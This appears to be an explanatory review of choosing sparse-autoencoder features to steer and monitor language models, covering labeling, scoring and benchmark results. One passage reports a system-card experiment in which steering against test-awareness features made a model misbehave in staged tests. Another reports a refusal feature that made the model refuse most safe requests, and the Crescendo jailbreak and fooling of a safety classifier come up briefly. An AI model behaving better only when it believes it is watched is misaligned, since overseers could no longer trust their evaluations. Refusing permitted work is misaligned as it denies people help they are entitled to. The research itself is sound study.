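# Choosing Interpretable Features by Hand or by Automated Search, for Steering and Monitoring Language Models

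## Features, steering and monitoring

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers usually control a model by training it further or by writing instructions into its prompt. Other methods work on the numbers that the model computes between input and output. Some directions in those numbers correspond to things a person can name, such as French text, flattery or bugs in code. Researchers use these directions for *steering*, which changes the model's output by adding to or editing the numbers while the model runs, and for *monitoring*, which reads the numbers to detect a property of the input or of the model's behaviour.

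A single collection of such directions can hold thousands or millions of entries, so steering and monitoring require a way to select among them. A person can read descriptions of the directions and pick a few, or an algorithm can rank them or set weights on all of them at once. The choice of method affects how well the steering or monitoring works and whether anyone can tell afterwards what it does.

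### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. Most steering work uses the activations of the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output.

The obvious way to read an activation is one number at a time. Inside a layer's MLP block, the part that transforms each token's vector separately, each number is the output of one neuron, but a neuron often stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns very little from seeing that neuron fire, and turning it up risks changing several unrelated things at once.

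According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. These directions can overlap because any one text involves only a few concepts, so concepts whose directions overlap rarely appear together.

Neurons can still be useful, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, account almost completely for how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. Learned features give a roughly equally compact account. But a small set of neurons can still be hard to interpret. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe both neurons and learned features, and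 the descriptions of neurons were significantly worse at predicting when they fired.

### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are overlapping directions, the task is to recover the directions from the activations. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a large sample of a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths:

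$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $u_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one. A *feature* is one entry $i$ in this scheme: a direction $d_i$ together with a strength $f_i(x)$ on every token. The full set of features is the SAE's *dictionary*. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small:

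$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The penalty is needed because a dictionary normally has many more features than the activation has numbers, so the same activation can be written as a sum of features in many ways. It favours sums with low total feature strength, which tend to use few features.

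For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, $x = (3.1, 4.0)$, and there are three features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses $u_1 = (1, -1)$, $u_2 = (-2, 1)$ and $u_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with biases 0, 0 and −0.06. The first two sums are −0.9 and −2.2, so ReLU sets both to zero. The third is 1.86 + 3.20 − 0.06 = 5. The feature strengths are therefore (0, 0, 5), and a decoder without a bias returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 4.0), whose first number is 0.1 less than the original.

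With $\lambda = 0.01$, the loss is 0.01 for the error plus 0.05 for the penalty, or 0.06. Another encoder could have rebuilt the activation perfectly from the first two features, at strengths 3.1 and 4.0. Its error would be zero but its penalty would be 0.071, so the slightly inaccurate reconstruction from one feature has the lower loss.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from the AI company Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance of the originals, leaving up to 35% that no feature describes. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

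A penalty on total strength pushes every strength down, including those that should be large. The later Gemma Scope dictionaries, which cover Google's open Gemma 2 models and appear in much steering research, avoid this by penalising the number of active features instead. They also replace ReLU with a function that leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and returns zero below it (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*).

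### Where labels come from

This training does not name the features. A *label* is a short description of what a feature responds to, and a language model has to write the labels for a large dictionary. Paulo and colleagues recorded feature strengths over a sample of ten million tokens. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 snippets, each 32 tokens long, on which the feature fires. They marked the firing tokens and asked the model to describe the pattern. For one feature that fired on "retreat", "regression" and "go back to", the model's label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

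The choice of snippets matters quite a lot. Labels written from only the strongest examples were clear but missed much of the feature's weaker activity, while labels written from the whole range of strengths were sometimes too vague to mean much. Other pipelines add contrasting examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a prompt with ten documents on which the feature fires and ten on which it doesn't.

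A feature's label is a guess about what activates it. In the standard test, a second language model receives the label and some new text, and predicts whether the feature activates there. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scores a label by the fraction of held-out passages for which this prediction is correct, so 80 right out of 100 gives 0.8. If half of the passages activate the feature, random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

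Paulo and colleagues call this kind of test detection. They also used fuzzing, in which the second model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage match the label. They compared both with an older method, simulation, in which the model predicts the feature's strength on every token. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With Llama 70B, scoring 100,000 features cost an estimated $676 by fuzzing and $18,700 by token-by-token simulation.

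More recent protocols make the test harder. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models test each other's labels, partly on passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. A label too broad to distinguish the two features will tend to fail on these passages.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) let an AI agent revise feature labels after testing them on prompts it designed. One feature was first labeled as being about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responded to informal French. Across features, a revised label ranked first 64% of the time when GPT-4o mini did the revising and 79% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of revision, because each original label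 was ranked against up to four revisions. With four revisions, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good.

All of these tests concern when a feature fires, but steering depends on how turning the feature up changes the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. For labels that describe a feature's effect on output, they proposed a separate score based on text the model generates under the intervention.

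### Steering with a feature

The simplest way to steer with a feature is to add its direction to the activation at one layer, on every token, while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

The factor $\alpha$ controls the steering strength. The scale $m_i$ is often the largest strength that the feature reached on a reference set of text, so an $\alpha$ of 1 means roughly as strong as the feature naturally gets.

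Researchers can instead fix the feature's strength at a chosen value, which they call clamping. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and an error term, the part the SAE failed to capture. They set the feature's strength in the reconstruction to the chosen value and add the error back unchanged. The model then continues its computation from the edited activation.

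Clamping a feature and adding a fixed amount of its direction have different effects only when the feature is already active. In the toy example, the third feature has an activation of 5. Clamping it to 8 adds 3 units of its direction and gives (4.9, 6.4), while adding 8 units gives (7.9, 10.4). On a token where the feature is inactive, both operations add 8 units.

The best-known demonstration used a feature that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They typically needed values outside the range a feature reaches on ordinary text, and mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model tended to repeat a single token indefinitely. Anyone steering with a feature therefore has to find the range of strengths that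 works for it. Even within that range, steering may cause *off-target effects*, or unintended changes in behaviour.

### Monitoring with features

Monitoring requires only the encoder, which turns each token's activation into feature strengths. A rule then turns these strengths into an alarm. The simplest rule is a threshold on one feature. Jørgensen and Hansen flag a text if the fraction of its tokens on which a feature fires exceeds a cutoff $\tau$, which they choose from values between 0.05 and 0.95.

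A *probe* can combine many features. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that multiplies each strength by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(b + \sum_i w_i f_i(x)\right), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

With strengths (0, 0, 5), a weight of 0.8 on the third feature and a bias of −3, the total is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. An algorithm usually fits the weights to labelled examples by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows steeply when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. Researchers often fit a probe directly to the raw activation, without a dictionary, which produces a direction that nobody has labelled.

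### Contrastive data and the difference of means

Fitting requires examples, and for behaviours these are usually *contrastive data*, which combine examples that show the behaviour with examples that lack it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses contrastive data built from multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model reads that its developers want it to use more slang and must choose whether to consent. The positive example is the question followed by the letter of the consenting answer, and the negative example is the same question followed by the other letter. Since only the letter changes, subtracting one example's activations from the other's cancels most of what they have in common.

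That subtraction is itself a steering method. Average the activations over the positive examples, average them over the negative ones, and take the difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j^{+} - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} x_k^{-}$$

If activations on the positive examples average (3, 5) and those on the negative examples average (2, 1), the vector $v$ is the difference, (1, 4). To steer, one adds a scaled copy, $\alpha v$, to the activation. To monitor, one takes the dot product of $v$ with each activation and compares the result with a threshold. Panickssery and colleagues computed such a vector in less than five minutes on a single GPU.

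A difference-of-means vector can be computed from a small number of unpaired examples. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 synthetic examples of each kind. Because the vector is easy to compute and requires no dictionary, it is the natural baseline for methods that require one. Anyone who has trained an SAE with millions of features should be able to show what it adds over this baseline.

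Templeton and colleagues made an informal comparison of this sort on seven concepts, using vectors built from only one or two examples of each kind. Features and vectors steered about equally well on two concepts, and only features worked on the other five. The researchers noted that vectors built from more data might do as well as features or better. On the larger benchmark described next, difference-of-means vectors did beat dictionary features.

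### How AxBench rates steering

Steering is easy to demonstrate and awkward to measure. A model that writes "bridge bridge bridge" has certainly taken up the concept. AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced and which later work often reuses, deals with this by rating three things at once. The steered model answers ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. A judge, itself a language model, then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept ($C$), how well it follows the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

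$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero. The "bridge bridge bridge" answer might get 2 for the concept, but it gets 0 for fluency, so its score is 0. An ordinary average of 2, 2 and 0 would be 1.33.

This makes published averages a little hard to interpret. A mean of 1 could come from a method whose answers all score 1, or from one that gets full marks on half its answers and zero on the rest.

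Steering strength greatly affects the result, so Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for each concept. They use five instructions to choose the best strength and report the score on five others. These five are a small set of *held-out data*, examples that are not used to choose features or fit weights.

### Who decides what

Steering with several features adds a weighted sum of their directions, $x' = x + \sum_i w_i d_i$, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum of their strengths. Designing either one means choosing a list of weights, one for each feature in the dictionary, with zeros for the features left out. Every method requires choosing which weights are nonzero, what values they take, and what evidence to base those decisions on, but methods differ in whether a person or an automated search makes these choices.

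| Decision | Hand-picking | Score-based selection | Weight optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features | A person picks a few after reading labels and examples | An algorithm ranks the features by a number and keeps the top ones | An algorithm, since any feature whose weight ends up at zero drops out |
| What weights | The person, by trying strengths and looking at the output | Often a fixed rule, or a sweep over a few strengths | The algorithm, which sets many weights together to minimise a loss |
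| On what evidence | The person's own judgement of labels and sample outputs | Whatever data the score uses; a person chooses the score | Usually contrastive data; a person supplies the examples and writes the loss |

In practice, people combine manual selection with automated search. A researcher may shortlist five features by their labels and let a search algorithm set the steering strengths, or run an optimiser over the whole dictionary and then manually remove the features that look irrelevant.

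## Choosing features by hand

In the simplest form of hand-picking, a person searches the feature labels for candidates, reads the examples that activate each candidate most strongly, steers the model with it at several strengths, and then keeps or rejects it.

### The procedure

Templeton and colleagues mostly found features by giving the model a prompt about the concept and listing the features that fired most strongly on a chosen token. The features' labels showed them at a glance what each one was. They relied less on searching the labels for a word such as "flattery", because labels are short and sometimes wrong. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest feature was the one for the bridge itself. The next strongest were features for the word "bridge" in several languages, for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for the names of particular bridges and for landmarks such as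 Machu Picchu.

A single prompt also activates features for punctuation and syntax. To remove these, the researchers used several prompts about the concept and kept only the features that fired on all of them. They often dropped any that also fired on unrelated prompts. They found more candidates among features whose directions were close to a good candidate's.

Reading the examples is like running an experiment, because each new example can rule out a guess about what a feature represents. One feature fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python function, so it could have been a feature for Python or for typos. But it also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it did not fire on typos in English prose. It also fired on a division by zero, so "typos in code" was too narrow. Templeton and colleagues settled on errors in code generally.

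Then they steered with the feature. When they clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on buggy code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. Both results fit the label, so they kept the feature. At this step, the person decides what counts as a pass and usually how many prompts to try.

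### Why the Golden Gate Bridge was an easy case

The bridge feature passed every step. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 of its activations against the label. Essentially all of the strongest were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were more likely to be on references to other bridges and San Francisco sights. The feature was also the most active one on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language the researchers tried. Steering with it produced the model that described itself as the bridge.

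Almost everything about this case was favourable. The bridge has a proper name, so anyone can tell whether a text mentions it. The dictionary had a feature for it, whereas Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Success was easy to recognise, because any mention of the bridge counted and nobody needed the model to stay good at anything else. Refusing dangerous requests is a much harder target, because no single word marks it and the model has to keep answering harmless requests.

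Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the exercise on Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a feature with an equally clear-cut meaning and chose one for mentions of coffee. The steered model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee, where the original model had written about margaritas. Another feature, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". When they suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Coffee is a more common topic than coffins, so a person who read only a few top examples could easily miss that the feature responds to the letters.

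### Twenty-nine features for social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after the bridge demonstration, reports tests on 29 features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers picked them by checking the contexts in which each one fires for links to social bias and political ideology. The full list, in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), includes ageism, gender stereotypes, political neutrality, opposition to abortion and, less obviously, Asian food.

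The researchers first tested how strongly they could steer the model before its accuracy dropped. They tried nine strengths between −20 and 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. For all 29 features, accuracy held up between −5 and 5, a range they call the sweet spot, and fell sharply outside it. At a strength of 12, a feature for awareness of gender bias led the model to answer a prompt about a nurse by discussing men in elementary teaching.

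Ronge and colleagues point out a gap in this test, because a feature that does nothing would also leave accuracy intact. Showing whether steering works requires separate evidence, and the bias tests provide some. Raising the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions by 50%, as expected from its label. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

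The feature for awareness of gender bias did worse. On BBQ, a benchmark that measures nine kinds of social bias, turning the feature up over the same range raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A person reading the label might well have expected the feature to reduce bias, and would have had no reason to expect a change in age bias.

Two features did reduce bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ. One was for neutrality and impartiality, the other for multiple perspectives and balance. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the bias score by 17% for age and 7% for disability, but by only about 3% overall. The neutrality feature slightly reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ, and the other did not. The researchers identified these two as the best of 29 from the same benchmark results that they reported, so the size of the effect is probably a little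 overstated, although luck is a less likely explanation for a fall on all nine dimensions than for a fall on one.

Prompting had effects comparable to those of feature steering. Durmus and colleagues instructed the model to hold various views on abortion, and the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83% depending on the instruction. The share of anti-immigration answers also varied, from 16% to 51%, so off-target effects are not unique to feature steering.

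### A feature for refusal

In the other early test of hand-picking, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more dangerous requests. Their dictionary had 24,576 features. They asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to do, and collected the 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, some of them adversarial. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

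So a person chose the prompt, and the feature was selected by testing every candidate in a small pool. The table compares the result with the original model and with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety before it answers. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

| | Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
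|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At 12, the model refused nearly every unsafe request but also two thirds of the safe ones. Its MMLU score fell to 36%, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on these exams, so the lost accuracy came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model picked option C much more often than any other.

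The 250 prompts came from the same Wild Guard test set as the refusal rates, which favours the winning feature somewhat, but not enough to explain a gain of more than 30 points. The feature also helped against Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that was not used in the selection. Clamping the feature to 12 cut the attack's average success rate from 56% to 33%. The system prompt cut it to 29%, with almost no loss on the exams.

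To test whether the problem was specific to the refusal feature, the researchers also steered with a feature for Western philosophy from the same pool. Accuracy fell even further in some tests, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Repeating the refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B had similar but milder effects. Refusals of unsafe requests rose from 60% to 80%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. Steering Phi-3 Mini only when a separate classifier flagged a prompt as unsafe avoided most of the damage, but it reduced the gain in refusals by about ten points, and an attacker could try to fool the classifier.

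### Hand-picking in 2025 and 2026

Those two studies date from 2024, and their models and dictionaries are now old. People still choose features in much the same way, including when a company examines its own model before release.

For example, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, describes steering against ten features that might represent the model's awareness of being tested. The model had often remarked during behavioural tests that it seemed to be in a test, and the researchers wanted to know whether it behaved well because it thought so. Four of the features had become more active during training on prompts that test for misbehaviour. The researchers found the other six through what they call "ad-hoc methods", such as looking at which features were active when the model mentioned being tested. The feature labels include "Fantasy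 / fiction", "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God". The researchers also tuned the steering strengths ad hoc, and ran the same experiment with four vectors computed from contrasting prompts.

The unmodified model never misbehaved in 100 staged opportunities to do so. Steering against some of the chosen directions raised the rate to at most 8–9%. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so steering at that strength does not cause misbehaviour in every direction. The researchers raise another possible explanation, that their directions mix awareness of being tested with good behaviour. They consider this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the features seem to concern ethics. For the features, this argument relies on labels, and the gender bias feature's label was a poor guide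 to its effects.

Researchers still pick some features by hand to supplement automatic scores. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They started with the features whose labels scored best, manually added others that fire often, and removed a few unsuitable ones, ending with 67. They were looking for the best case, and say they were "iteratively searching for steerable features".

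Even so, off-target changes outnumbered on-target ones. The most precise feature produced a purely on-target change in 11.3% of reports. A feature for notifying someone of findings by telephone added a collapsed lung to one report, which would be a serious error in a hospital. The feature's label had scored 0.86 out of 1 for predicting where the feature fires.

### What hand-picking offers

There are still good reasons to choose by hand. Each feature comes with a stated reason, so a reader of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card can object to any of the ten labels. Choosing by hand also leaves few parameters to fit. The refusal intervention has only two, a feature number and a clamp value, so it has little capacity to overfit its examples.

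Choosing features by hand also needs no training set. O'Brien and colleagues found their candidates with one prompt, whereas a difference-of-means vector requires contrastive data. This is useful when examples are scarce, such as for behaviour a model has rarely shown. Someone must first train the dictionary, which took them about a week on one GPU, but the same dictionary then works for any number of concepts.

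### Where it breaks

The most basic problem is that a label describes what activates a feature, not what the feature causes. Anthropic drew this lesson from the bias study, and later work has measured how often the two differ. Steering with the candidate feature is supposed to reveal any difference, but a test at only one strength can also mislead.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examined a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in a small Qwen model. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. As the feature was turned up, the disclaimers disappeared, and at a middling strength the model answered in a contemplative, philosophical voice instead. Only a minority of those answers were fully coherent, but steering a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B switched the model cleanly from disclaimers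 to speaking as a collective "we". Someone who tried only one strength would have seen one of these behaviours and named the feature after it.

A concept can also be spread over several features, and larger dictionaries make this worse. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. O'Brien and colleagues identified five features that affect refusal. Choosing only one feature misses the rest of the concept, and testing features one at a time can make each look unimportant.

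Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features for philosophical and reflective language. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of the content with placeholder words. To check whether the larger combined push explained this, they also tried random directions of about the same total size. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

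*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with several similar features works better than steering with one. But each added feature needs its own strength. With five strengths to try for each, three features give 125 combinations and ten give almost ten million, which is too many for people to compare by reading the outputs.

The size of the dictionary also limits choosing by hand. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million features that ever fired. Reading them all at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years. The 29 features in the bias study are roughly one in 400,000 of them. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) required sorting every feature in a dictionary into a few categories. The researchers judged this infeasible by hand and had a language model do it from the features'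 labels for about $20.

A person choosing features by hand sees only those that a label search or a prompt brings up. Bouzid and colleagues found that 46% of the labels in their dictionary scored below 0.5, the score they expected from random guessing. A label search is unlikely to find features with such poor labels, however useful the features might be.

### The search that nobody records

Trying candidates until one works is itself a search, even if a person does it one afternoon with a notebook open. Suppose a useless feature has a 5% chance of looking good on a handful of prompts. The chance that at least one of $n$ useless features looks good, if the tests are independent, is

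$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

If none of the features tested has a real effect, the chance that at least one appears to work at the 5% significance level is 5% for one feature and 64% for 20, assuming the tests are independent. Trying several steering strengths for each feature raises this chance further. If a write-up presents only the best feature, readers can't tell how many features and strengths were tried.

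This weakens two of the advantages above. A hand-picked feature has few parameters, but the person may have tried hundreds of combinations of feature and strength before choosing them. It needs no formal training set, but the prompts on which the person tested the candidates served as one. If the demonstration uses those same prompts, it is weak evidence of how the feature will perform on new ones.

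Some studies report enough to judge how selective the researchers were. O'Brien and colleagues report a pool of 52 candidates, and Anthropic listed all 29 features in the bias study, including those that did nothing useful. A description such as "ad-hoc methods" gives no such count. The comparison with random features in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment helps show that the ten chosen directions differ from arbitrary ones, but it doesn't correct for the number of candidates and strengths the researchers tried before choosing them.

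## Ranking features with an automatic score

Anyone can repeat a search that ranks features by an automatic score, and such a search covers features that no label search would find. The ranking depends on what the score measures, and the scores in use fall into two families that can produce very different rankings.

### Observational and causal scores

An *observational score* measures how a feature's strength varies with the behaviour while the model runs normally. The simplest one applies the difference-of-means calculation to feature strengths instead of raw activations:

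$$D_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_i(x_j^{+}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} f_i(x_k^{-})$$

Counting how often the feature fires, instead of how strongly, gives the difference in activation frequency. If each example has an outcome $y$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, researchers can use the correlation between strength and outcome:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

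Correlation only picks up straight-line relationships. Mutual information also picks up others, such as a feature that has a middling strength whenever the behaviour occurs. It divides the feature's strength into bins $a$ and compares how often each bin occurs with each outcome against how often the two would coincide by chance:

$$I_i = \sum_{a,\,y} p(a,y)\,\log\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

A *causal score* measures how the model's output changes when someone alters the feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose one that they call the output score. They first pass the feature's direction through the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token predictions, and keep the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. Then they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up very high. Among the 20 tokens,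 they take the one that the model now ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Since the unsteered value is usually close to zero, the score is roughly the probability the steered model gives to one of the feature's own tokens. It requires no examples of the target behaviour, but it contains no information about that behaviour. A high score means that the feature pushes the output in a predictable direction, but the user still needs a label to know which direction. Wang and colleagues use a related score based on the model's confidence in its next token.

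Gradient attribution does take the target into account. The researcher chooses an output $F$, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ gives the rate at which $F$ changes as each number in the activation changes, so the expected effect of adding one unit of a feature's direction is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)\,\right]$$

where the average runs over prompts. One backward pass per prompt, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient, and a dot product then scores every feature. The output score needs a separate run for each feature. At the six seconds that Arad and colleagues report, a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 27 hours on one GPU.

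### Three features ranked both ways

Suppose someone wants a model to more often advise users to see a doctor. They collect four answers, two with this advice and two without, and use them to compare three features, which are invented for this example. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the word "doctor" per unit of steering.

| Feature | Strength on the four answers (advice, advice, none, none) | Difference in means | Correlation | Gradient attribution |
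|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms in the question | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Formal tone | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.71 | −0.10 |
| About to name a professional | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Both observational scores rank the symptoms feature first and the professional feature last. Gradient attribution ranks the professional feature first and the formal tone feature last.

The difference matters when steering. If "doctor" starts with a probability of 10%, adding two units of the professional feature raises its log-probability by about 1, which brings the probability to 27%. Adding two units of the symptoms feature brings it to only 11%, and adding two units of formal tone lowers it to 8%. The symptoms feature tracks the advice perfectly because questions about symptoms lead to it, but the model may compute the advice from other features.

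The symptoms feature is the best of the three for monitoring on these examples, because a detector has to track the behaviour but doesn't have to cause it.

Arad and colleagues found this split in real dictionaries. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and computed an input score as well as the output score. The input score is the fraction of a feature's top activating tokens that also appear in its list of 20 promoted tokens. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed.

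One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write fluent English about a girl whose "hair was a mess", or something similar.

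### The AxBench result

AxBench brought feature selection into dispute. Wu and colleagues took 500 feature labels for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and used each label as a concept to steer towards. They steered with the feature that had that label, so a bad label lowered the feature's score.

Averaged over the four layers, these features scored 0.165 out of 2, and difference-of-means vectors scored 0.239. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.615.

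The other methods learned from 144 examples for each concept, while the features came with only a label. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues also used the examples to choose a feature. They ranked features by AUROC, the probability that a feature activates more strongly on a random positive example than on a random negative one. An uninformative feature scores 0.5.

Choosing features this way raised the average detection AUROC on new examples from 0.695 to 0.917, not far below the 0.942 of difference-of-means vectors. But the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. This shows fairly directly that choosing features by an observational score can improve monitoring without improving steering.

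Wu and colleagues say that better labels might raise the features' scores. The labels they used came from an automatic pipeline that favours descriptions of single tokens and misses more abstract concepts.

### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues reran the test on Gemma 2 9B and removed every feature whose output score fell below a threshold. They report a two- to threefold improvement in steering, enough to compete with methods that learn from examples. The table shows their results next to the original ones.

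| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported by Wu and colleagues** | | |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Feature that the label belongs to | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Feature with the best AUROC | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| **Reported by Arad and colleagues** | | |
| All features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

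The claimed improvement comes from comparing 0.546 with 0.191 and 0.470 with 0.140. But Arad and colleagues got higher scores even without filtering, so much of the difference does not come from selection. Within their own experiment, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by a modest 21% at layer 31.

The two experiments differ in several ways. Arad and colleagues sampled their own instructions and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. They say the instructions and the instability of such judges might explain the higher baseline.

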